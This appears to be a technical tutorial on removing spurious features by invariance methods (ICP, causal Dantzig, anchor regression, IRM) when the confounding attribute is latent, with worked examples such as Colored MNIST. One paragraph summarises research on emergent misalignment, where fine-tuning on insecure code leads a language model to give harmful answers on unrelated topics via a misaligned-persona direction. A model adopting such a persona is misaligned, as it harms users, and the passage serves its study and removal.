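# Removing spurious features by invariance when the confounding attribute is latent

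## Spurious features, confounders and environments

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data, but whose relation to the label can change in other data. A classifier that relies on one does well on data like its training set but does badly, sometimes worse than guessing, when the relation changes. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists medical models that diagnosed pneumonia or dementia from hospital identifiers or image quality, image classifiers that used photographers' tags, and a model that predicted sheet-metal quality from production speed instead of the relevant forces on the metal.

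Researchers use two main kinds of methods to remove spurious features. Invariance methods compare several sources of data and keep only the relations that hold in all of them. Erasure methods delete a known attribute from the numbers a model computes internally. Both depend on extra information about the data, and that information is often missing.

### Why ordinary training does not prevent it

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on these photographs fails on a cow standing on a beach, because sorting landscapes into green and beige was enough to make its training error small. Nothing in the photographs or their labels indicated that the labels referred to the animals rather than the scenery.

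The training procedure here is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to fit a model. One pools all the training data and chooses the predictor $f$ with the smallest average loss,

$$\frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \cdots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n},$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the prediction for input $x_i$ lies from its label $y_i$. Nothing in this sum depends on why a feature predicts the label. If the background carries any information that the animal's shape does not already give, a predictor that uses the background can reach a lower loss, and ERM selects it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, call this reliance "a feature, not a bug". As long as future examples come from the same distribution as the training data, ignoring the pasture would waste information. The cow on the beach breaks that assumption.

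This accounts for the case where shape alone leaves some doubt about the label. It does not explain why networks also use backgrounds when shape settles the matter completely. One common explanation is simplicity bias: gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's weights, tends to find simple rules first, and a patch of green is simpler than the outline of a cow. That is probably part of the story. But Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, built tasks that exclude it. In their tasks a straight boundary on the shape features separates the classes perfectly, while the spurious feature is only partly predictive. They took images of handwritten digits, made 0–4 one class and 5–9 the other, and attached a two-valued number to play the part of the background. As they raised the training correlation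 between that number and the label from none to perfect, the classifier's out-of-distribution accuracy fell steadily. (Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data whose distribution differs from the training data, here with the spurious relation reversed.)

They trace the failure to two kinds of imbalance, one geometric and one statistical. The geometric imbalance affects max-margin classifiers, which separate the data with the smallest possible weights. Separating a few examples by shape takes smaller weights than separating many, so these classifiers use the background for the many examples that fit the correlation and a little shape to correct the few that do not. The statistical imbalance affects gradient descent, which puts weight on the background early in training because most examples fit the correlation. Training of any realistic length leaves some of that weight in place, even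 where endless training would remove it. A classifier can therefore rely on a spurious feature even when another feature in the data predicts the label perfectly.

### Three ways a spurious relation arises

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here $Y$ is the label, $Z$ is an attribute such as background or writing style, and $F$ is the trace that the attribute leaves in the input. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish three graphs in which $F$ predicts $Y$ but has no effect on it.

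In the graph $Y \to Z \to F$, the label generates the feature, as would happen if an annotator marked every positive example in red ink.

In $Y \leftarrow U \to Z \to F$, $U$ is a confounder, a common cause that makes the label $Y$ and the attribute $Z$ correlate although neither causes the other. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if both treatments work equally well, the expensive one correlates with bad outcomes, because the patient's prior health affects both the prescription and the outcome. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from text. Book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book buyers may also be more likely to mark reviews as helpful. The type of product then makes cheerful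 language correlate with helpfulness votes.

The remaining graph is $Y \to S \leftarrow Z$, where $S$ records whether an example entered the dataset. Veitch and colleagues imagine a collection of films with at least 100 reviews each. If most romantic comedies attract that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, then horror predicts a high score inside the collection, even if genre and score are unrelated across all films. Better sampling would remove this correlation, but not the one between waterbirds and water, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* classes as "world-induced". Water is spurious here only because the task is to classify birds; it would be the relevant feature, and the bird spurious, if the task were to classify habitats.

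Much of the machine-learning literature uses "confounder" for the spurious feature, a usage the same survey criticizes. Here the word keeps its causal meaning of a common cause. The looser phrase "confounding attribute" covers any attribute associated with the label in a dataset, whatever causal graph produced the association.

ERM is vulnerable to all three. Grunenwald and colleagues planted artificial cues in two text collections and a set of film plots, using each mechanism in turn, and then reversed the cue in the test data. The accuracies of the ERM classifiers, before and after the reversal, were these:

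| Source of the cue | Helpfulness of book reviews | Topic of news articles | Genre of film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label generates it | 81.4% → 11.7% | 81.0% → 41.7% | 81.2% → 14.7% |
| Common cause | 86.9% → 50.1% | 86.2% → 24.4% | 74.0% → 62.2% |
| Selection | 84.3% → 54.4% | 92.6% → 75.6% | 79.4% → 20.9% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the news articles, which have four classes, and 50% on the other two datasets. The losses range from 12 to 70 percentage points. They are not a basis for ranking the mechanisms, because the worst mechanism differs between datasets and the cues differ in form.

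### Environments

An environment is one of several data sources or conditions in which the task is the same but other relations in the data may differ. Examples are two hospitals, two countries, or formal reviews and tweets. Formally, each environment $e$ has its own joint distribution $P^e(X, Y)$ over inputs and labels. Invariance methods aim for a predictor whose loss stays low in the worst environment, including environments not yet sampled.

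The idea comes from causal statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, treat environments as experimental settings, such as measuring gene activity with and without some genes knocked out. If an experimenter disturbs any variables except the target, the distribution of the target given all its direct causes does not change. Peters and colleagues need to know which setting each measurement belongs to, but not what each intervention did. However, they mostly assume that no hidden confounder influences the target.

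An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment considered. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. This difference is evidence that grass is an unreliable feature, but pooling the photographs hides it. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that standard practice discards such evidence. The compilers of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits, shuffled the writers to make the training and test sets similar, and so lost the information about what stays stable across writers. Splitting the shuffled data at random does not recover this information, because two random halves have the same distribution.

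Environments therefore have to differ in the spurious relation and agree in the one of interest. With a confounder this is a delicate requirement, as Grunenwald and colleagues work out. If only the link from $U$ to the attribute $Z$ varies, the environments are suitable. If the effect of $U$ on the label varies, no stable relation involving $U$ is left to find. In between lies an awkward case where both links stay fixed and only the frequency of $U$ changes. Every causal mechanism is then the same everywhere, yet the probability of a label given the attribute, which for a confounder with the values 0 and 1 is

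$$P^e(U{=}1 \mid Z)\, P(Y \mid U{=}1) + P^e(U{=}0 \mid Z)\, P(Y \mid U{=}0),$$

still changes with $e$, because nobody observes $U$ and the best guess about it depends on how common each value is. Stable causes do not guarantee a stable predictor when some of the causes are hidden.

### Representations, directions and probes

Peters and colleagues work with measured variables. Images and texts don't come with separate variables for attributes such as background and tone, so methods for such data usually work on a representation, the vector of activations that a model computes for an input at some layer. Grunenwald and colleagues, for example, used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model whose weights they kept fixed, to turn each text into 768 numbers. They then trained a single linear layer on those numbers.

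A direction is a vector $v$ in that space along which an attribute varies. If $h$ is the representation of a biography, and the product $v \cdot h$ tends to be high for women and low for men, then $v$ is a direction for gender. The usual way to look for a direction is to train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation. This training requires examples labelled with the attribute. If the probe succeeds, the attribute can be read from the representation, but the model's predictions may not depend on it.

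Both families of remedy use these tools. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Concept erasure transforms a representation to remove information about a chosen attribute.

### What "latent" can mean

A latent attribute affects the data, but nobody recorded it, so it has to be estimated. Authors use the term for situations that differ widely in how much of the attribute can be recovered.

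In the mildest case, the confounding attribute is visible but unlabelled. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) illustrates its method on coloured digits, where colour is the bias and the method has no colour labels. Someone who suspected that colour was the problem could add the labels in an afternoon.

Elsewhere "latent" describes a common cause that nobody measured. Prashant and Ribeiro (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, study a hidden variable $U$ that affects both inputs and labels and whose distribution shifts between training and test. The right prediction for an input is an average over the possible values of $U$,

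$$P(Y \mid X) = \mathbb{E}_{P(U \mid X)}\left[P(Y \mid X, U)\right],$$

so it moves when $U$ does. Annotating the inputs more carefully may not help here, because the inputs may hold only a faint trace of $U$. Prashant and Ribeiro rely on one additional observed variable. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, draw a conclusion that is uncomfortable for invariance methods: when a hidden confounder shifts, good generalisation requires relations specific to each environment, and invariant relations alone are not enough. They offer this as the reason why plain ERM so often matches methods designed to beat it. They also find that proxies, measured variables that carry information about the confounder, reduce the damage.

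Finally, an attribute can be visible only inside a model. For example, in emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a pretrained language model (training it further on a smaller dataset) on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) links this effect to a direction in the model's representations that corresponds to a misaligned persona. The base model can contain this direction without coherently expressing it in its output, so reading the output would not reveal it.

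The three situations can coincide. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the insecure-code dataset as a case of confounding. The dataset's makers generated the examples by instructing a model to write code with hidden vulnerabilities, as a malicious actor would. That instruction is a common cause of the task (insecure code) and of a persona (someone concealing bad intent), and every example carries both. When the makers presented the same code as teaching material, the broad misalignment did not appear, which is good evidence that the persona caused it, not the code. Nobody had labelled the persona or had reason to before the effect was discovered. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for the persona in the weights of the fine-tuned model.

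### Shape and colour

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from MNIST as a small example of the problem. The digit's shape class, 0–4 or 5–9, agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, because they flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green according to the resulting label, so the label generates the colour and there is no confounder in the strict sense. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in environment 1, 90% in environment 2, and 85% when the two are pooled equally. In the test data, it agrees only 10% of the time.

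Given the label, errors in shape and errors in colour are independent, so the frequency of each combination is a product. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, write out the pooled distribution, and the test column follows in the same way:

| Which features match the label | Pooled training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.6375 | 0.075 |
| Colour only | 0.2125 | 0.025 |
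| Shape only | 0.1125 | 0.675 |
| Neither | 0.0375 | 0.225 |

The choice between following shape and following colour matters only when they point to different labels. In the pooled data, they disagree and colour is right in 0.2125 of all cases, while they disagree and shape is right in 0.1125. The most accurate rule therefore always follows colour. Both features are right in another 0.6375 of cases, so this rule scores 0.6375 + 0.2125 = 85%. Colour is also the better choice in environment 1 alone, but by a smaller margin (0.20 against 0.15). On the test data, the colour rule scores 0.075 + 0.025 = 10%, while the shape rule scores 75%, the same as in every other environment.

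Trained networks come close to these calculated accuracies. Arjovsky and colleagues' ERM network reached 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, and Lin and colleagues measured 86.4% and 14.5%. Both test accuracies are slightly above 10%, presumably because shape has some influence on the predictions. A network given only grey images scored 73.0% at test, so shape was learnable.

If we know which environment each image came from, we can see that colour's agreement with the label changes from 80% to 90% between environments while shape's stays at 75%. If we have a colour label for every image, we can delete colour from the representation without knowing the environments. With neither, we have only the pooled column, where colour is the better feature. Invariance methods need environments and erasure methods need attribute labels, but one or both are missing when the attribute is latent. The question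 is how much of these methods' guarantees still holds when the missing information must first be estimated, with error, from the pooled data or from a model's own activations or weights.

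## Testing which measured variables predict stably

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters and colleagues proposed, uses a table of measured variables whose rows are labeled by environment. It searches the candidate variables $X_1, \dots, X_p$ for direct causes of a target $Y$. With high probability, every variable it returns is a direct cause. This guarantee assumes there is no hidden confounder.

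### The procedure and its guarantee

ICP goes through every subset $S$ of the candidates, including the empty one, and tests whether the distribution of $Y$ given the variables in $S$ is the same in all environments. In the linear version, this means that a regression of $Y$ on $S$ has the same coefficients everywhere and leaves residuals (the errors of the fit) with the same distribution. ICP discards each subset that fails the test at a chosen error level $\alpha$, such as 5%, and returns the variables that all the surviving subsets share:

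$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S \text{ not rejected}} S.$$

The linear version assumes that a set $S^*$ of direct causes determines $Y$ in every environment $e$ through the same equation,

$$Y^e = \mu + \gamma^* \cdot X^e + \varepsilon^e,$$

where $\gamma^*$ is nonzero only for the variables in $S^*$. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ must be independent of the direct causes and have the same distribution in every environment. As before, the environments may disturb any variable except $Y$.

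Under these assumptions, $P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha$. A valid test wrongly rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$, and if the test keeps $S^*$, the intersection contains only variables in $S^*$. Errors on other subsets do not affect this bound, so ICP needs no correction for the number of tests it runs. The guarantee covers only false inclusions, so ICP can still miss direct causes. With a single environment it should return nothing, because even the empty subset is then stable.

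Suppose that $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$ with $\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = 1$, and that $X_2 = Y + N$ is a noisy consequence of $Y$. The variance of $N$ is 1 in environment 1 and 4 in environment 2. Let the variance of $X_1$ also change, from 1 to 2. With unlimited data, the four regressions give these results:

| Predictors | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of $Y$: 2 | Variance of $Y$: 3 | No |
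| $X_1$ | Coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | Coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | Yes |
| $X_2$ | Coefficient 0.67, residual variance 0.67 | Coefficient 0.43, residual variance 1.71 | No |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | Coefficients 0.8 and 0.2, residual variance 0.8 | No |

When the regression already includes $X_1$, the variable $X_2$ acts as a second, noisy reading of $Y$. Its best weight is $1/(1 + \mathrm{Var}(N))$, which falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as the reading gets noisier. Only $\{X_1\}$ passes the invariance test, so ICP returns $X_1$. A regression on both variables would predict better in both environments, but its coefficients would differ between them.

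If the variance of $X_1$ had stayed at 1, $Y$ would have had variance 2 in both environments, so the empty subset would have passed and the intersection would have been empty. Disturbing only the spurious variable shows that it is spurious but not that $X_1$ is a cause. Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify all the direct causes in a linear Gaussian model if, for example, each variable other than $Y$ has an environment that disturbs it alone.

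They tested ICP on measurements of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment was 160 samples of unmodified yeast, and the other was 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They held back the deletions needed to check the results. ICP reported eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check, and six were right. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time, and none of four rival methods got more than two of its eight strongest pairs right. In simulations, ICP kept its false discovery rate within the guaranteed 5% limit, while every rival's rate reached 40% or more. This control reduced ICP's power to detect causes. It was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of 100 simulated settings, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

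### A hidden common cause

Now let an unmeasured variable $U$ affect both the cause and the target:

$$X_1 = U + N, \qquad Y = X_1 + U.$$

$U$ has variance 1 in both environments, and $N$ has variance 1 in the first and 3 in the second. $X_1$ is still a direct cause of $Y$ with coefficient 1, and the equation for $Y$ never changes. But a regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ estimates

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_1)} = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, U)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_1)} = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{Var}(N)},$$

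which is 1.5 in environment 1 and 1.25 in environment 2. The excess over 1 arises because $X_1$ carries information about $U$, and it carries less when $N$ is noisier. ICP therefore rejects the true cause. It also rejects the empty subset, because the variance of $Y$ rises from 5 to 7. No subset is left, and the method returns nothing.

Measuring $U$ would solve the problem. A regression on $X_1$ and $U$ gives each a coefficient of 1 in both environments, and $\{X_1, U\}$ passes the test. An estimate of $U$ would restore stability only as far as the estimate is accurate.

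An empty result can thus mean that too many subsets passed or that none did. The second case is evidence that an assumption is wrong, so in the yeast study Peters and colleagues made no prediction for a gene unless at least one subset fitted reasonably well. Hidden confounding can also make ICP return a wrong variable instead of an empty set. They give an example in which the only measured direct cause is $X_2$, but ICP returns $X_1$, an indirect cause. However, if the data contain no independences that arise by numerical coincidence, every variable in the intersection of the truly invariant subsets still affects $Y$ at least indirectly.

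Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, work out which hidden causes are harmless. If a hidden variable lies on the path from $X$ to $Y$, $X$ counts as a direct cause. If it affects $Y$ but has no connection with the measured causes, it only adds to the noise. In a simulation with three hidden variables of these kinds, their version of the test found the correct causes in 92% of runs. Both cases require that the environment does not directly affect the hidden variable. Christiansen and Peters (2018), in *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference*, point out that even a hidden cause unconnected with the measured ones breaks invariance if its mean shifts between environments, because the mean of $Y$ given $X$ then shifts too.

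### Replacing the test

With a confounder like $U$, what remains is a property that Borriero and colleagues call weak invariance. The equation for $Y$ and the distribution of its noise are the same everywhere, but the noise correlates with the causes. Regression coefficients are then the wrong thing to compare. Peters and colleagues suggest asking instead whether some coefficient $b$ gives $Y - bX_1$ the same distribution in all environments. In the example,

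$$\mathrm{Var}(Y - bX_1) = (2-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(N),$$

which stays the same when $\mathrm{Var}(N)$ changes only if $b = 1$, the true coefficient. ICP with this test keeps its guarantee as long as the choice of environment affects neither $U$ nor $Y$ directly. The difficulty is computational. Ordinary regression cannot find $b$, and the cost of trying a grid of values grows exponentially with the number of variables.

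Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, avoid the grid by asking for less. They look for the $b$ at which the average of $X_1(Y - bX_1)$ is equal across environments. With one predictor and two environments, the solution is a ratio of differences,

$$b = \frac{\mathbb{E}_2[X_1 Y] - \mathbb{E}_1[X_1 Y]}{\mathbb{E}_2[X_1^2] - \mathbb{E}_1[X_1^2]} = \frac{5 - 3}{4 - 2} = 1.$$

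$U$ adds the same amount to $\mathbb{E}[X_1 Y]$ in both environments, so the subtraction removes it. With many predictors, the ratio becomes a system of linear equations, which can be solved without searching over subsets. The method also works when the predictors are measured with error, if the error has the same distribution in every environment.

Causal Dantzig needs a linear model and environments that act only by adding an independent shift or noise to the predictors. The distribution of the confounder $U$ must stay the same across environments. If the variance of $U$ also rose to 2 in environment 2, the formula would give $(7-3)/(5-2) = 1.33$, and a reader could not detect the error from that number alone.

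Anchor regression has a different aim. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, want good predictions under shifts of limited size, whether or not the coefficients are causal. An anchor $A$ is a variable that the rest of the system does not influence, such as an environment label. Write $R = Y - b \cdot X$ for the prediction error and $\mathbb{E}[R \mid A]$ for its average within an environment. Anchor regression chooses the $b$ that minimises

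$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid A])^2\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{E}[R \mid A]^2\right].$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares, and larger values penalise errors that differ on average between environments. In a linear model, this objective equals the largest squared error under any shift that points in the same directions as the observed differences between environments and is at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as strong.

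Their example has a hidden $H$, an anchor $A = \pm 1$, and the equations $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, where $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. At test time, a fixed shift replaces $A$. The equations imply these squared errors:

| Method | Coefficient | Shift 0 | Shift 1.8 | Shift 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove environment averages ($\gamma = 0$) | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
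| Least squares ($\gamma = 1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma = 5$) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| True causal effect ($\gamma \to \infty$) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same error under every shift of $X$, but it is the best of the four only when the shift is large. Its error is not constant when the hidden confounder shifts, and in a second example with such shifts, it did worse than least squares at every shift strength. The direct causes alone may therefore not be the best choice for reliable predictions.

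Anchor regression detects only differences in averages. In the example with $X_1$ and $U$, the environments differ in variance and all the averages are zero, so the penalty is zero for every $b$. Whatever the value of $\gamma$, the method returns the pooled least-squares coefficient, which is 1.33 for environments of equal size.

Christiansen and Peters keep ICP's search over subsets but change the hypothesis. Their condition, h-invariance, requires the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ and a hidden variable $H$ to be the same everywhere. If $H$ were unrestricted, any subset could satisfy this condition, because $H$ could take a different value for every observation. They therefore let $H$ take only a few values.

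Suppose that a hidden binary variable, independent of $X$, sets the slope of $Y$ on $X$ to 1 or 3. If the two slopes are equally common in one environment, but 80% of observations in another have slope 3, the ordinary regression slope moves from 2 to 2.6, and ICP rejects $X$. Yet a mixture of the same two lines fits both environments, in different proportions. "Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference in the Presence of Discrete Latent Variables" presents a method that fits such mixtures and tests whether the lines agree across environments, with control of false discoveries in large samples. The method also groups observations by their probable hidden state. It cannot represent a confounder that varies continuously, such as a Gaussian $U$.

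### The cost of searching subsets

ICP has to consider $2^p$ subsets of $p$ variables, which is more than a million for 20 variables. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues preselected ten candidate genes per target and tried subsets of at most three. Martinet, Strzalkowski and Engelhardt (2022) warn in *Variance Minimization in the Wasserstein Space for Invariant Causal Prediction* that preselection can discard direct causes before the test begins.

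The faster version of ICP can miss differences between environments because it fits one regression to the pooled data and compares only the means and variances of the residuals. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, construct a case in which the coefficient on a non-cause is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, but the residuals from the pooled regression have the same distribution in both. The fast test accepts both the set containing only this variable and the set containing only the true cause, so the intersection of the accepted sets is empty. The slower version, which predicts each environment from a regression on the others, would detect the difference.

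Martinet and colleagues reduce the number of tests from $2^p$ to $p$. A variable is in the intersection of all invariant subsets exactly when no invariant subset excludes it, so one can test each variable by searching for the most stable predictor that leaves it out. Each test is now a difficult optimisation problem, so much of the computational work remains.

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Even with only two environments, a linear model and exactly known covariances, it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty subset of the variables has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. An algorithm that solved every case quickly would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have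 no quick solution. The problem stays hard even when the environments determine a single correct answer, so more data would not help. There is also no quick way to get a reasonable approximation in general. In sparse regression, by contrast, a standard relaxation predicts well under mild conditions even if it picks the wrong variables.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Zhang and colleagues try to do well on the cases that arise in practice. They score each subset by how much its regression changes between environments. With two environments and the default weighting, the score is the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients plus the squared change in the residual variance. In the first example above, $\{X_1\}$ scores 0, $\{X_1, X_2\}$ scores 0.27, the empty subset scores 1 and $\{X_2\}$ scores 1.15. The lowest score is 1 without $X_1$ and 0 without $X_2$, which marks $X_1$ as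 necessary and $X_2$ as dispensable.

Zhang and colleagues find these minima with a mixed-integer solver, using a 0/1 indicator for whether each variable is in the subset. The solver lets the indicators take fractional values to get a lower bound on the score of a family of subsets. It discards the family if that bound is no better than the best score found so far. If it stops early, it can still bound how far its answer is from the optimum. In their experiments, the resulting test found more true causes than ICP while controlling false discoveries. The worst-case running time is still exponential, as the hardness result suggests it must be.

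Testing variables one at a time can misidentify causes when there is a hidden confounder. In the example with $U$, no subset of the measured variables has a stable regression. No stable subset exists without $X_1$, then, but the same is true of any irrelevant column, so a test based on this score would classify every column as a cause. One has to check first that some subset is stable. Zhang and colleagues assume no hidden confounding in their main model and propose a different score for data that have it.

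### Why activations do not fit

ICP needs a list of candidates that contains the causes as separate entries, and a network's activations are not such a list. Gu and colleagues illustrate their problem with photographs of cows and camels, but they start from three features that someone has already extracted: body shape, background colour, and the temperature or time when the photograph was taken.

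Testing every subset of a network's activations is infeasible, since DistilBERT's 768 activations have about $10^{231}$ subsets. A guarantee about direct causes also doesn't apply to activations, because none of them directly causes the label. The network computes them from the input, and changing one alters neither the animal in the photograph nor its label. One could still look for activations that predict stably, but choosing among individual coordinates is a poor way to find them.

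Suppose that a network stores the variables of the first example as two activations, $a_1 = X_1 + X_2$ and $a_2 = X_1 - X_2$. When $Y$ is regressed on $a_1$ alone, the coefficient changes from 0.5 to 0.38 between the environments. With $a_2$ alone, it changes from −0.5 to −0.2. When both are included, the coefficient on $a_2$ changes from 0 to 0.3. ICP rejects every subset and returns nothing, although $(a_1 + a_2)/2$ is exactly $X_1$ and predicts $Y$ equally well in both environments. The stable feature is a direction in the representation, so finding it requires searching over combinations of activations, as invariant risk minimisation does.

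## Learning a representation that is invariant across environments

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which searches over representations instead of subsets of variables. The goal is a representation $\Phi(X)$ on which the same classifier $w$ is optimal in every environment. In the example with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, the representation $\Phi = (a_1 + a_2)/2$ meets this condition because the best coefficient on it is 1 in both environments. IRM needs an environment label for each training example, but no list of candidate features and no labels for the spurious feature.

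### The two-level objective

Let $R^e(f)$ be the average loss of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, and let $w \circ \Phi$ be the predictor that applies $\Phi$ and then $w$. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The sum is the ordinary training loss. The constraint requires that no other classifier $\bar w$ on the same representation has a lower loss in any environment. The problem has two levels because checking the constraint for even one $\Phi$ requires a separate minimisation in each environment.

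With squared error or cross-entropy, the best classifier depends only on the average label given the representation. The constraint therefore holds when $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h]$ is the same in all environments for every value $h$ that they share. ICP is stricter because it requires the whole distribution of the residuals to match. If $Y$ is noisier in one environment than in another, ICP rejects the true causes, while IRM can still keep them.

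A constant representation also satisfies the constraint if the average label is the same in every environment, but it predicts badly. Minimizing the sum of losses rules it out whenever a more informative representation also satisfies the constraint.

### Shape and colour in log-odds

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, which makes the problem small enough to solve exactly. The shape bit $x_1$ and the colour bit $x_2$ each equal $+1$ or $-1$, according to the class they point to. If a bit agrees with the label with probability $p$, the best prediction from that bit alone has log-odds of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ in favour of the class it indicates:

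| Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | log(0.75/0.25) = log 3 | log(0.75/0.25) = log 3 |
| Colour | log(0.80/0.20) = log 4 | log(0.90/0.10) = log 9 |

Errors in shape and colour are independent given the label, so the best classifier on both bits adds their log-odds. An image whose shape and colour both point to class 1 has odds of 3 × 4 = 12 to 1 in environment 1 and 3 × 9 = 27 to 1 in environment 2, so no classifier that uses both bits is optimal in both environments. The classifier $\log 3 \cdot x_1$ is optimal in both environments among classifiers that use only shape.

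Kamath and colleagues check every way of grouping the four combinations of shape and colour. Apart from shape alone, only two representations are invariant: a constant, and the product $x_1 x_2$, which records whether shape and colour agree. Neither carries information about the label, so the best prediction from either is 50:50. IRM selects shape because predicting from shape gives a loss of 0.56, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50:50 on every image.

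### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

Nobody can solve the two-level problem directly for a deep network. Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version, IRMv1, in several steps. They begin by replacing the constraint with a penalty, so that the objective becomes

$$\sum_e \left[R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \Phi, e)\right],$$

where $D$ measures how far $w$ is from the best classifier in environment $e$ and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

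For a linear regression, the obvious choice of $D$, the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best coefficients, fails even on the example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $X_2$ is a noisy consequence of $Y$. Take the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$ with $w = (1, 0)$, so that the predictor ignores $X_2$. In environment 1 the best coefficients on $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 0.5, so for nonzero $c$ the best coefficients on this representation are 0.5 and $0.5/c$, and the squared distance is $0.25 + 0.25/c^2$. The distance is zero at the correct solution, $c = 0$, but it grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero, so gradient descent would move away from that solution.

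Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by not computing the best coefficients at all. They measure instead how badly $w$ violates the equations that define those coefficients:

$$D(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}^e[\Phi\Phi^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}^e[\Phi Y] \right\|^2.$$

In the example this equals $c^2$ in both environments, a smooth function with its minimum in the right place.

One loophole remains. Halving $\Phi$ and doubling $w$ leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks the penalty, so training could drive the penalty to zero without removing anything spurious. The remedy is to fix $w$. Arjovsky and colleagues show that for linear predictors a single number, $w = 1$, is enough, so $\Phi$ can output the prediction itself. The violation of the equations is then, up to a constant, the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$. That derivative exists for other losses too, which gives the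 final form:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

The number $w$ is never trained. The derivative is zero in an environment when multiplying all the predictor's outputs by a constant slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss there. For a predictor that uses only colour and outputs log-odds $b \cdot x_2$, the derivative is

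$$b \left( \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b}} - p \right),$$

where $p$ is the rate at which colour agrees with the label. It vanishes at $b = \log 4$ in environment 1 and at $b = \log 9$ in environment 2, so apart from $b = 0$ no colour rule escapes the penalty.

### Choosing the penalty weight

With $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is ERM. On the pooled shape-and-colour data, ERM learns $\log 3 \cdot x_1 + \log 5.67 \cdot x_2$. Its loss, summed over the two environments, is 0.71, compared with 1.12 for the shape rule. Its derivatives are 0.058 in one environment and −0.058 in the other, so their squares sum to only 0.0067. The shape rule therefore has the lower objective only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 62. Even then, the optimum uses colour a little, because adding a small colour weight $\delta$ to the shape rule lowers the loss in proportion to $\delta$ but raises the penalty only in proportion to $\delta^2$. Reliance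 on colour decreases as $\lambda$ grows and reaches zero only in the limit.

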